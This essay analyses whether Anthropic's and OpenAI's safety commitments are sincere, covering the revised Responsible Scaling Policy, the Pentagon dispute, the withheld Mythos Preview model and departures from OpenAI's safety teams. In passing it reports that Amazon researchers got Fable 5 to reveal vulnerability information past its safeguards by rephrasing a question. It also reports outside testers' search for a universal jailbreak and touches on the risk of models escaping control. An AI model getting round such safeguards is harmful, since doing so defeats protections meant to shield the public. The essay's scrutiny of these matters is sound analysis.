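Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust some real power by letting it demand an external review of a Risk Report and approve or reject Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Version 3.3 made a threshold easier to cross in one way and harder in another. Under version 3.0, a model crossed it by significantly helping a skilled team make a weapon far more destructive than Covid-19. Now the weapon need only be as destructive as Covid-19, but the model has to be able to replace one of a few hundred leading specialists.

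The most important change in version 3.4 concerned automated research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now defines the threshold as crossed if a model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation. Anthropic clarified that the second condition is not met if AI tools greatly speed up research but the overall pace stays constant because other sources of progress have slowed. The same threshold determines which models count as highly capable, so it also limits when the company's promise to delay applies. The company now shares fully unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees rather than everyone with regular clearance, citing its growth and the sensitivity of some information.

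By April 2, five weeks after publishing the Roadmap, Anthropic had met two of the goals in it. One was to launch ambitious security research projects, which is much easier than succeeding at them. The company replaced that goal with more detailed ones.

### Why Anthropic says it changed course

Anthropic's main reason for the change is a collective action problem: if it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic used the same argument to justify its founding, and now uses it against a promise that once made the argument more credible. Anthropic added that the situation "has not yet arisen," so it based the change on a forecast.

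The argument's strength depends on the danger. Suppose five companies sell models that could help someone make a biological weapon, and an attacker needs only one of them. In this invented example, the chance of an attack is 10 percent whether five or four of the models are on sale. Every company can then truthfully say that its marginal risk is zero, though together they are responsible for the entire 10 percent.

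Now suppose the danger is a model escaping its developer's control, and each company independently runs a 2 percent risk of this. The total is again about 10 percent, but it falls to about 8 percent if one company stops. Marginal risk is therefore a much better excuse when the danger is misuse than when it is loss of control, which has been one of Anthropic's main concerns from the beginning. Anthropic could reply that its customers and researchers would move to a less careful rival and raise the risk there. That is possible, but Anthropic would need evidence about where they would go and how much less careful the rival is.

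In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons. One was that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still unclear, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. This uncertainty made it hard to persuade others to act when Anthropic reached a threshold.

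The company also blamed a political climate that favored economic growth and competition over safety, and security requirements that no company could meet alone. It cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that the highest level of protection for model weights, SL5, was "currently not possible." But Anthropic now recommends that the industry adopt security roughly in line with SL4, the level below. RAND's finding about SL5 is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic couldn't have met the standard it now proposes.

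Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, published his own, longer defense of it. Karnofsky had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He argued that the old policy had done some good. To meet ASL-3, teams across the company had to build classifiers (programs that block dangerous requests), keep them running and deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked. He doubted this would have happened without a public target.

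The higher levels worked much less well, in Karnofsky's view. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to secure the models against foreign governments by then without pausing, possibly for years. Staff had no realistic target. They also knew that declaring a model dangerous could damage the company enormously, which pressured them to conclude that it wasn't. Karnofsky did not think they had made any unreasonable decisions, but he had felt the pressure himself.

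Anthropic's own records show that this pressure would have been greatest at its threshold for models that can do the work of an entry-level researcher. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before it released version 3.0, the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold. If it had, Anthropic would have had to explain in detail how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. Anthropic acknowledged that confidently ruling out a crossing was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, as it had promised when it launched the previous Opus model.

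Karnofsky's point about incentives is good and matches what experiments on motivated reasoning would predict, but it doesn't show that Anthropic should drop the commitment to pause. If staff are reluctant to find that a model has crossed a line because the result would be a pause, the company could instead let someone else decide. Anthropic did move toward external review, but it requires it only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out a lot, or when the trust asks.

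Karnofsky also considered keeping the pause commitment while adding the Roadmap and Risk Reports, but he thought teams would not know which plan to follow, and that abandoning the promise at the last moment would look worse than a deliberate revision. He believes a unilateral pause could be right in some circumstances and has a private document describing them. If he or Anthropic published such a list, outsiders would again have something specific to compare with the company's conduct.

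### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Karnofsky argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but accepted that the company was responsible for making it look more binding. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company as Ulysses had bound himself to the mast. Some had told him that the company was aiming for security against state-backed hackers and would pause if it couldn't achieve that.

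Habryka supported this with a public exchange from 2023. A critic had complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic could not have read the policy. In 2026 Hubinger explained that he had been describing what the text required, not predicting that Anthropic would never change it. Those are different claims, but the complaint was about what the company would do, and a reader of Hubinger's reply would have believed that Anthropic would pause if the conditions were met.

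Drake Thomas conceded more, writing that many employees, himself included, had presented the commitments in 2023 and 2024 as much more ironclad than they proved to be, and that this showed "pretty poor judgement." His admission is strong evidence because he had a reason to defend the company. Thomas also disclosed that staff had widely accessible discussions of something like version 3.0 as early as January 2025. For the next 13 months, while Anthropic issued two minor revisions, outsiders were relying on a commitment that some staff were preparing to remove.

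Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic had broken promises that people relied on, though it had done so openly and in advance. He thought this was much better than quietly changing the rules just before a release, but still a reason to trust the company less. He suggested that Anthropic now describe its plans as intentions and stop using the word "commitment." He also expected "you should see one of the other guys" to become an excuse for releasing almost anything, and promised to admit his mistake publicly if Anthropic ever carried out a long and costly pause.

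Mowshowitz and Habryka objected to what Anthropic gained from its promise to pause while that promise stood, including recruits and a ready answer to critics. Neither thought Anthropic should pause merely because it had once said it would. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought the company should never have published it.

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. They reasoned that Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and eventually use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the third option, partly because they had never thought a pause likely, and partly because the new reports would tell the public more about models in internal use. They still worried that other companies would copy the retreat without the added openness, and that Anthropic would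 be "grading its own homework." They also thought that a company so worried about collective action problems should be pushing harder for regulation.

They mostly judge whether the new policy is better than the old one, while Habryka and Mowshowitz ask whether Anthropic's word is reliable. Both can be right, because a company may improve its policy by withdrawing a promise it was never going to keep, and in doing so confirm that people were wrong to believe the promise.

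Chris Painter of METR worried that after the change, the danger might rise gradually without any single moment prompting anyone to act. Under the old policy, crossing a threshold was a definite event that could set off an alarm.

### What forecasters expected

Habryka and Hubinger had tried to settle part of their disagreement in October 2023. Hubinger thought there was a reasonable chance that the RSP's security requirements would force a pause. Habryka saw them as a checklist that Anthropic could complete whenever it chose. So Habryka set up a market on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. Users could bet on whether the security requirements then in force would lead Anthropic to stop scaling for at least a month.

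The market's probability was 21 percent at one point and 11 percent later. Mowshowitz reported that it was near zero after version 3.0 came out. One participant thought even a one-month pause might be a token gesture and saw only about a 5 percent chance of a pause long enough to solve the underlying problems.

Traders could have set a low price even if they thought Anthropic was sincere. The company could avoid a pause by completing the security work in time, as it had promised to try to do, and it reported that it had met the ASL-3 standard. Traders also had to allow for revisions, because the market would resolve to "no" if Anthropic replaced its commitments with ones that weren't clearly stronger. Only 29 people had traded, without real money at stake. Still, the market shows that an outsider in the first years of the RSP could see that a pause was unlikely, and that people who treated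 one as nearly certain were relying on what Anthropic's staff told them.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI wrote a similar exception into its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. The exception allowed OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

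On paper, OpenAI's exception is stricter than either of Anthropic's later positions, because it applies only after a rival has released something dangerous. Anthropic's 2024 clause could apply when a rival was merely about to cross a threshold, and under version 3.0 no rival needs to have done anything, because the general promise is gone. A weakness of OpenAI's clause is that the company decides for itself whether the conditions are met, but outsiders could at least see the release that triggers it.

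The two companies' later conduct also bears on Anthropic's forecast. When Karnofsky defended version 3.0, he did not believe that any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like the RSP. Six months later, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, and its largest planned run for longer, partly because of its Preparedness Framework. It then released GPT-6 Astra, which held the capability record until Claude Fable 5.2 surpassed it.

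OpenAI's pause lasted two weeks, far less than the several years Karnofsky feared, and came just after a serious security failure. He could reasonably say that it was not a significant slowdown. Still, OpenAI kept its place at the frontier, which suggests that Anthropic could have kept a narrower promise, such as a pause of fixed length while outsiders examined a model.

### What Anthropic could have known in 2023

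People usually change their minds on the merits because they have learned something, so it matters how much of the case for version 3.0 was already available when Anthropic made the original promise.

METR had already discussed the problem of rivals in 2023, when it introduced the idea of such policies, and had suggested an exception for a company whose competitors were rushing ahead. Anthropic chose a much narrower exception. In a footnote, it rejected the argument it now relies on, explaining why other companies' dangerous models would not excuse its own.

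The difficulty of keeping foreign governments from stealing model weights was also foreseeable. Habryka says he repeatedly told Anthropic employees that they would not manage it, and that almost all of them dismissed him. RAND published its report on securing model weights in May 2024. Five months later, in version 2.0, Anthropic described its required safeguards as "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning." That was true of the ASL-3 measures, which the company later put in place. But on the same page, it also said it expected some future models to need protection from state-level thieves.

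Anthropic could partly have foreseen that its thresholds would be ambiguous. In 2023 it called the tests "fundamentally difficult" and noted that experts disagreed about the threats. It could not easily have known that a model would go more than nine months without being shown to be either safe or dangerous. Any rule that heavily burdens the people who apply it when they declare danger gives them a perverse incentive not to declare it, though staff may have needed to work under the rule to learn how strong the pressure was.

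The changed political climate is the best candidate for new information behind the revision. In late 2023, Britain was about to host a summit on AI safety and the White House was preparing an executive order, so binding rules for the whole industry looked much more likely than they did by 2026. The Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman wrote that the company had "misjudged what the environment would look like." But Karnofsky, who knew the revision best, denied that a recent discovery about regulation had prompted it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, also pointed out in reply to Anthropic's staff that a promise to act alone is worth most when governments won't act.

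So most of the reasons were available in 2023, and critics outside the company were already stating some of them. That makes it less likely that Anthropic held its original position on the merits and abandoned it because the evidence changed. The timing is also evidence against this, because the promise barely constrained Anthropic while the higher thresholds were far off, and Anthropic withdrew it when its leaders thought they might soon cross them. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon came the same week, but the drafts were much older.

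Cynicism doesn't fit the record well either. Anthropic spent heavily to meet ASL-3, reported its own minor lapses, and announced the end of the pause commitment before any model had triggered it. Hubinger defended the policy in public and agreed to a bet that could embarrass him. It seems more likely that people who wanted to work at the frontier with a clear conscience found a policy that let them do so, and did not look hard enough at whether the company could keep it. That would be motivated reasoning, and it would explain why they were so impatient with critics who asked whether the policy would hold.

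Anthropic's founding argument, that it could do good only from the frontier, was a better guide to its later behavior than the RSP was. Anyone who accepted that argument in 2023 had reason to expect that Anthropic would not stop while its rivals continued. The same argument gives its leaders a safety reason to break any future promise that would take Anthropic off the frontier.

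## Anthropic's refusal of Pentagon terms and its withheld model

On February 26, 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its Claude models for every lawful purpose, two days after dropping its pause commitment. About six weeks later it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to sell to the public. Both decisions seemed likely to cost the company money, so both might be costly signals. How much they reveal depends on what Anthropic's leaders expected to lose, which may differ greatly from what the company actually lost.

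### Two limits on military use

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans." Citing a court opinion, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. According to the opinion, he met Dario Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree.

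Amodei refused a day early and gave a different reason for each limit in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He argued that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objected to weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved because he considered current AI too unreliable. He supported partly autonomous weapons, thought fully autonomous ones might be critical to national defense, and had offered to help the department make them more reliable.

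The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reported. Anthropic said that, as far as it knew, its limits had never affected a government mission. The two sides were therefore arguing mainly about who would decide on future uses and what the words meant. A promise to obey the law would not rule out Amodei's example, because buying the records is legal. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the department's last compromise included "legalese" that would let the department ignore the safeguards whenever it liked.

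A company loses no business by banning a use that no customer wants. Anthropic's limits may have been of that kind until the department demanded their removal, so the February refusal is much more useful for judging its sincerity than the original contract.

### The designation and the lawsuits

President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "supply chain risk," and three days later his department ordered it removed within 180 days. Amodei had written that the government reserved this label for foreign adversaries and had never applied it to an American company.

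The department relied on two legal designations, so Anthropic sued in two courts. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August a federal judge in California largely sided with the company, ruling that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against it. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case. The court had not answered by November 20, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that a rehearing seemed likely.

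These rulings concern the government's powers and conduct, but one passage in the Washington opinion bears on Anthropic's sincerity. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform tasks the department considered authorized. That fear makes sense only if Anthropic might act on its limits even when doing so was inconvenient, since a company that had adopted them for show would have little reason to sabotage a paying customer.

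OpenAI made its own agreement with the department during the dispute. In a leaked memo, Amodei called Sam Altman's public statements "straight up lies." Fortune (2026) reports that he later apologized for the tone, saying he had written the memo within hours of a chaotic series of announcements. Altman replied indirectly that it was "bad for society" for companies to abandon democratic norms.

Amodei had said the Pentagon would contract only with companies that accepted any lawful use. If the Pentagon held OpenAI to that policy, OpenAI took the business on terms Anthropic had refused, and the comparison favors Anthropic. If OpenAI obtained equivalent limits in different words, Anthropic's losses came partly from a failed negotiation and are weaker evidence of what Anthropic would give up to keep the limits.

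### What Anthropic expected to lose

Anthropic's annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled to a full year) was roughly $14 billion in February, according to Particle.news. The $200 million contract would be 1.4 percent of that if the Pentagon paid it all in one year, and 0.7 percent a year if it paid over two. The share is slightly smaller when based on the first-quarter revenue of $4.8 billion reported in Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, because the company was growing so fast.

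The label threatened much larger losses, which Anthropic's executives estimated in court filings in March. Reuters summarized the filings in *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*, published in The Standard.

| Possible loss | Amount | Share of $14 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue from existing and expected Pentagon contracts | More than $150 million | 1.1% |
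| All expected yearly revenue from the public sector | More than $500 million | 3.6% |
| "Multiple billions" across the whole business, read as $2 billion | $2 billion | 14% |

The executives were trying to convince a judge that the company was being seriously harmed, so they had a reason to choose high figures. But some of their examples were specific. One partner had switched to a rival's model for a Food and Drug Administration project, ending an expected $100 million in business. A financial technology company had halved a $10 million contract, and more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic because they were worried about being associated with it.

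These estimates came after the refusal. On February 26, Amodei knew that the department was threatening to end the contract, apply the label, and invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defense. He pointed out that the last two threats were contradictory, since the label implied that Claude was a danger and using the Act implied that it was essential. He may have suspected a bluff. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* told customers that the label could legally affect only their work on Pentagon contracts. If the company's leaders had believed this when they refused, they would have expected the wider damage to be limited.

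A rough formula for what they stood to lose is:

expected cost = loss of Pentagon revenue + (chance of the label × further loss if it came)

Suppose Anthropic's leaders expected to lose $150 million a year from the Pentagon, saw a 10 percent chance of getting the label, and thought the label would cost another $1 billion. Their expected cost was $250 million, or 1.8 percent of revenue. If they instead saw a 50 percent chance of getting the label and thought it would cost another $3 billion, their expected cost was $1.65 billion, or about 12 percent of revenue.

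Refusing also had benefits, which offset part of what Anthropic lost. Many OpenAI employees had signed open letters supporting Anthropic's limits. If a competitor's staff felt that strongly, Anthropic might have lost valuable researchers of its own by giving in. A company concerned only with staffing could have accepted a small loss of revenue to keep them.

The likelihood ratio therefore changes with the expected cost. The probabilities of refusal in this table are invented. Like the refused contract example, the last column starts from a 33 percent chance that the company holds its position on the merits.

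| What Anthropic's leaders expected | Chance of refusing if they held the limits on the merits | Chance of refusing otherwise | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the merits afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A loss of about 2% | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 38% |
| A loss of about 12% | 40% | 10% | 4 | 67% |
| Either, with equal probability | 50% | 30% | 1.7 | 45% |

An outsider who can't tell which loss Anthropic expected has to use something like the bottom row. Anthropic's internal forecasts from the last week of February would be more useful than its later revenue.

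### What it lost, and what it gained

By June, Anthropic's annualized revenue had risen by $33 billion, to $47 billion. The $150 million a year that it expected to lose from the Pentagon was less than half of 1 percent of that increase. If one new dollar in 200 came from customers who admired the refusal, those customers more than replaced the lost contracts.

Nobody has shown how many customers came for that reason. Anthropic also released better models during those months, and demand was rising quickly enough to strain its supply of computing power. The growth doesn't prove that the executives' warnings were wrong either, because a company growing that fast could lose several billion dollars in sales even if its total sales never fell. To find the cost of the dispute, one would have to compare the $47 billion with what Anthropic would have earned without the dispute.

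The February decision was still a risk despite Anthropic's later success, unless its leaders saw that success coming. Any future refusal would be weaker evidence of sincerity, because they now know that the company can defy the government and still triple its revenue.

Some consequences were hard to foresee. In June, the Commerce Department's export controls forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Hegseth took the episode as proof that his department had been right to remove the company. But a security test by Amazon reportedly triggered the controls, which may have been unrelated to the Pentagon dispute. In its October filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits ended.

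Anthropic kept its position after the label took effect, when the danger to its business was much clearer than it had been in February. This is some further evidence of sincerity, but Amodei had by then publicly said that the company could not agree "in good conscience," so backing down would have been embarrassing even if the company was insincere.

### Mythos Preview and the charge of marketing

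Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, two weeks after accidentally leaking its existence. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software code that automated tools had run five million times without catching the flaw.

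Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. They were to use it to find and fix software flaws before attackers got a comparable model. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million worth of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

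Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, called the project "a big deal, and really necessary" in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. He expected models with freely available weights to take about six months to catch up at finding bugs. If he was right, early access would greatly help defenders for a short period. Platformer's writer, who is engaged to an Anthropic employee, thought the project could be seen as the company's founding argument in action, with a careful developer discovering a dangerous ability first and using the lead to protect others.

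The other view is that warnings about AI's dangers help sell it. 404 Media observed that many of the industry's critics agree with David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, that such warnings are self-serving because they make companies look more valuable and powerful. The launch of Mythos Preview fits that suspicion, as did OpenAI's decision in 2019 to withhold GPT-2. News that a coding model was too good at hacking to release could be very effective advertising for it. Anthropic also published a 244-page report on the model, its first for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

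Outsiders can check whether the warning was exaggerated. The maintainers of OpenBSD and the video software fixed the flaws Anthropic had described. For many of the flaws not yet fixed, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from its written descriptions. Once it releases a description, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company wrote that exact text in April. Anthropic is therefore unlikely to have invented the flaws, but an accurate warning can still be good advertising, and the company may have known that when it chose how to announce it.

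In August remarks quoted by Willison (2026), Amodei denied that AI leaders' warnings were the main reason the public disliked AI. He blamed a much older distrust of companies and governments, which he thought a cheerful marketing campaign would only deepen. Amodei was answering a related criticism, that the warnings hurt the industry, and did not address the view of critics like Sacks, who think the warnings help it by impressing investors and customers.

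In its share filing, Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." This is also weak evidence of Amodei's sincerity. Companies list risks in these documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and a cynical company with good legal advice would have included the same warning.

Warnings of this kind can also hurt the company that makes them. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Roytburg that companies building something powerful enough to scare people should expect the government to intervene. Anthropic had spent the spring telling officials what its models could do to computer security, and in June officials restricted the models. If the warnings were only marketing, Anthropic badly misjudged how officials would respond.

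### A shortage of computing power

Anthropic also had a practical reason to withhold Mythos Preview from the public. In a leaked draft of its announcement, it called the model very expensive to run and said it was trying to make it more efficient before any general release. After the free credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a chunk of text about as long as a word). Fable 5, which followed in June, cost 60 percent less. Even so, Anthropic planned to include it in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks until it had more capacity.

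A shortage of computing power helps explain why Anthropic did not open Mythos Preview to everyone in April, but not how it chose the users. If computing power had been the only concern, the company could have sold access to the highest bidders. Instead, it chose organizations based on the software they maintained and gave them free credits, enough to buy up to 800 billion tokens of output at the listed price. The credits cost Anthropic less than their face value, and several recipients were already its business partners, but the free use still took up scarce capacity that Anthropic could have sold.

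The shortage matters most for estimating how much Anthropic sacrificed. If Anthropic couldn't have served the model to the public anyway, it gave up much less revenue by withholding it than the model's capabilities would suggest.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

In April, Anthropic wrote that it did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally but hoped eventually to offer all its users models of that class. It first needed safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to test them on a less capable model. On June 9, nine weeks later, it released Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly the company had gone from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to selling a public version. Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026) noted that Anthropic had confidentially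 filed to go public just over a week before the release.

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic reserved for vetted partners. In Fable 5, separate AI systems look for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. They pass these requests to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting around the safeguards, and did not find one, but Britain's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a short period of testing.

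The product Anthropic called dangerous in April was therefore different from the one it called safe in June. The public version had protections that Mythos Preview lacked, and Anthropic continued to restrict the version without safeguards. Dianne Penn, a head of product at the company, said the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails."

Anthropic deserves some credit for stating this condition two months in advance. But it never said how well the safeguards had to perform, so outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards met the standard its staff had in mind in April or whether the standard fell as the release approached.

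During the same nine weeks, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, running the model had probably become cheaper, and competitors were catching up. When the Commerce Department intervened, Anthropic argued that rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. The cost test is hard to apply here too, because the marginal risk of releasing the model depends on what rival models can already do.

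The design of the safeguards is slightly more informative than their timing. Anthropic blocked Fable 5 from answering most questions about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones, and required business customers to let it keep their data for 30 days to help detect attacks. A company that cared only about sales would have done less. But the broad restrictions also allowed an early release. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to release Fable safely as soon as it could, even if the safeguards were too broad. It chose a worse product in June over a better one later, which a company worried about losing customers to a rival might also do.

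Soon afterward, Amazon researchers reportedly got Fable 5 to reveal information about software vulnerabilities, despite its safeguards, by rephrasing a question, and took their findings to the White House. Anthropic called the problem minor. Dozens of security executives signed a letter, organized by Stamos, describing the ability as normal for any model that writes secure code.

In April, Anthropic emphasized its model's danger, which made the model look important. In June, when danger was keeping its model off the market, the company emphasized how ordinary the ability was. The two statements are compatible, since a rephrased question drew out much less than the unrestricted model could do. Still, an outsider looking for motivated reasoning would notice that Anthropic's emphasis shifted with its interests.

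The company has kept some restrictions since the publicity faded. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that it deliberately left cybersecurity tasks out of the training of a later model, Claude Opus 5. In October it was still requiring security professionals to qualify for fuller access. These restrictions are hard to explain as a publicity stunt, although tiered access is also a sensible way to sell to security companies. Withholding Mythos Preview looks like real restraint that was brief and, given the shortage of computing power, required fairly little sacrifice.

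### Money from the Gulf

In July 2025, seven months before refusing the Pentagon, Amodei told staff in a message obtained by WIRED that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He acknowledged that this would probably "enrich dictators." The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes him as writing that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on." The American Bazaar quotes the same line, along with "I really wish we weren't in this position, but we are."

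Anthropic had turned down Saudi money in 2024, and Amodei had argued that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. He now estimated that the Middle East had more than $100 billion in capital and argued that staying at the frontier would be harder without it. Particle.news' *Anthropic to Seek Gulf State Investments Despite Ethical Concerns* reports that he planned to limit the deals to purely financial stakes that gave investors no influence over the technology. That limit would protect Anthropic's independence, but Gulf governments would still profit.

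This counts against the company on the cost test, because it relaxed a principle when keeping it became expensive. The memo is also good evidence against cynicism, because Amodei was writing privately to his own staff and called the decision "a real downside", where a self-deceiver might have found a reason to think that Gulf money would make the world safer. But he relied on the claim that Anthropic has to remain at the frontier, which is the premise most convenient for the company and the one he seems to have questioned least.

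Amodei's Pentagon statement contains a contrasting example. He wrote that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. By his figure, the lost revenue was at least as large as the Pentagon contract, but the decision was easier to reconcile with Anthropic's interests because some of those customers might have used Claude to build competing models.

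These choices are consistent with leaders who will accept financial losses for a principle as long as the losses don't threaten Anthropic's place at the frontier. Losing the Pentagon contract alone or some Chinese customers would not have threatened it, but Amodei judged that going without Gulf capital might have. The supply chain label is harder to explain this way. If he really expected it to cost billions and frighten investors, he risked the company's position for two limits on how its AI could be used.

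### Refusing a use and slowing development

Anthropic did not have to delay any model to refuse the Pentagon's terms. In his statement, Amodei argued for more military use of AI outside the two exceptions and noted with pride that Anthropic had been the first frontier developer on the government's classified networks. Withholding Mythos Preview didn't slow development either. Anthropic had already trained the model, the company's partners were using it, and a successor was on sale nine weeks later.

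The Pentagon refusal is still some reason to doubt that Anthropic's leaders are cynics about everything, because people who take a financial risk for one principle are more likely to mean what they say about others. It is much weaker evidence that they have judged the risks of building more powerful models impartially. Someone can sincerely refuse to help a government watch its citizens and also believe, because it is convenient, that the world is safer if their own company trains the next model.

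Outsiders could test that belief only if Anthropic gave up something it should keep under its founding argument, for instance by halting a training run while a rival continued. Anthropic withdrew its general promise to do so on February 24, the day Hegseth delivered his ultimatum.

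## Staff who left or were fired, and records opened in court

Companies choose which of their decisions to announce. Outsiders learn about many of the others from employees who leave and from lawsuits that force companies to hand over private records. There is more evidence of both kinds about OpenAI than about any other AI company, starting with a series of resignations in 2024.

### The promise of 20 percent

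In July 2023, OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured to this work over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

Leike said publicly that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time, and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. The Next Web quotes him as saying that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

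Whether safety had taken a back seat is partly a matter of opinion, but the complaint about computing power concerned a published promise. News reports that month, which Fortune (2024) summarized, found that OpenAI had not given the team the computing power it had promised. The promise covered a fifth of what OpenAI had in July 2023, not a fifth of what it would have later. If the company's supply quadrupled, the promised amount would be only 5 percent of the total. OpenAI still had three years to deliver it, but had already dissolved the team.

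That summer, Altman wrote that OpenAI had committed a year earlier to giving at least 20 percent of its computing power to "safety efforts across the entire company." The original commitment was for research on one problem, but Altman's version could include filtering abusive requests or making a product more reliable. OpenAI might have been able to meet this broader commitment without reallocating any computing power, by counting work it was already doing. It published no accounting for either version, so outsiders could not check.

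OpenAI later closed other safety teams. Its AGI Readiness team ended in October 2024, when Miles Brundage resigned, and the company disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, after 16 months. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a similar pattern at Meta and Google, in which executives support a safety team for a while, then lose interest as commercial pressure grows. When the team's members protest, the company dissolves the team in a reorganization and announces that safety is now everyone's job. But spreading safety staff across product teams can also give them more say over what a company launches. To tell whether a reorganization weakened or strengthened safety work, an outsider would need to know how many people and how much computing power the work had before and after the change.

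Brundage's reasons for leaving were milder than Leike's. Meyer (2024) reported in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that Brundage had complained about limits on what he could publish. He also wrote that it is hard to be impartial about an organization you work for, and that people are right to question policy ideas from industry because of its financial conflicts of interest.

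### Shares and silence

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who worked on forecasting and governance, resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly around the time it built AGI. OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from criticizing the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although his shares were worth about $1.7 million, which he put at roughly 85 percent of his family's wealth.

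Vox revealed the agreements in May. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known OpenAI could take back earned shares, but Vox then published company documents, signed by him, that gave OpenAI this power. He may have signed them without reading them closely. OpenAI said it had never used the power and would not use it in future. It also released former employees from the non-disparagement terms, unless the promise was mutual. Kokotajlo kept his shares.

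His refusal is still very strong evidence that he believed what he said about OpenAI, because he expected it to cost him most of his savings. It is much weaker evidence that he was right, since people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

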